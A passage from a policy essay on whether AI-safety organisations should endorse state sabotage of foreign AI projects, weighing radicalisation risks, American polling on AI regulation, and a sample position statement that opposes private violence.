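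The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. John Alioto, an AI engineer, went further than Weiss-Blatt and argued that Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes was violent rhetoric that had helped to bring about the moment. The podcaster Liron Shapira disputed this in their debate, *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*

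One criminal case can't settle whether endorsing sabotage encourages violence. If fear of extinction drives people to violence, a group that stops supporting sabotage but keeps warning about extinction will do little to reduce the danger. Violence has also accompanied new technologies without any such endorsement. *Beyond Misuse*, an analysis from West Point's counterterrorism centre, gives examples from the machine-breaking Luddites of 1811 to Theodore Kaczynski's 17-year bombing campaign.

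Endorsing one-sided sabotage would weaken the movement's best answer to a would-be attacker, which is that only a rule applied to everyone could work. A group that approves when a state's hackers wreck a single company's training run has to explain why an individual shouldn't try the same thing. It could point out that governments answer to voters and courts, but covert operations often escape both.

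Safety advocates can also help prevent violence. *You can't trust violence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how its author called AI companies to warn them about a former Stop AI leader who had disappeared after hinting at violence. The essay also defends state force to prevent extinction. Statements that reject violence "of any kind" leave it unclear whether a group would accept force under a treaty, so a group that would accept it should say so separately.

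### What Americans support

Polls give some idea of the public support the movement could lose. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July and found that 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June, Reagan Institute (2026) asked Americans whether the United States does better by acting decisively before threats grow or by showing restraint. Forty-six per cent chose decisive action and 49 per cent chose restraint. Opinion split by party, with 64 per cent of Republicans preferring decisive action and 66 per cent of Democrats preferring restraint.

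Neither poll asked about enforcing AI limits abroad. People who usually favour restraint might make an exception for superintelligence, and some who want AI regulated at home might oppose any treaty. Still, a group that ties domestic regulation to attacks on foreign projects risks turning a popular cause into an argument about foreign wars.

### The case for speaking openly

Avoiding the subject of force also has drawbacks, since a ban that nobody would enforce may restrain only the most conscientious developers. Yudkowsky says he mentioned airstrikes partly because critics would otherwise have accused him of not realising that somebody might have to enforce his treaty. He also thinks the public deserves to know the harm a policy could cause. But force needn't dominate the discussion, because countries frightened enough to risk war over AI would probably also be willing to spend enormous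 sums on safety research and offer generous terms to governments that stayed out.

States will also plan for sabotage whether or not safety experts approve. If the experts stay away, officials may hear only from people who want to beat China, and nobody may tell them that tampering can leave a model less predictable. Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, physicists who had both worked on the hydrogen bomb, published a detailed criticism of American missile defences in 1968. Readers took it seriously partly because the two men understood the weapons, and four years later the superpowers agreed to limit such defences. Their example supports having safety experts take part in the planning, which they can do without endorsing an attack.

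### What an organisation could say

A safety group could take a position along these lines:

> Governments may try to sabotage one another's AI projects, and they should plan now to prevent this from leading to war. We support limits that bind every country, including our own, with inspections and penalties agreed in advance. Force should be a last resort under those rules. We do not ask our government to sabotage foreign developers, and we oppose all private violence.

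The group could still publish estimates of how long sabotage would delay a project, or advise officials on which operations would be most dangerous. It would have to be equally willing to criticise a reckless developer at home. Newspapers might misreport its position, but the group could answer by quoting one sentence from its statement.

This position is hardest to hold in a case like the training run in B, where no agreement exists and only six weeks remain. The group could press A to share the engineers' warnings with B's government and to offer a matching pause by A's companies. If B refused, the group would have to admit that its position might let B finish a dangerous model. It could tell A's officials that sabotage might gain them about 24 days, and explain how it could go wrong, without asking them to go ahead.
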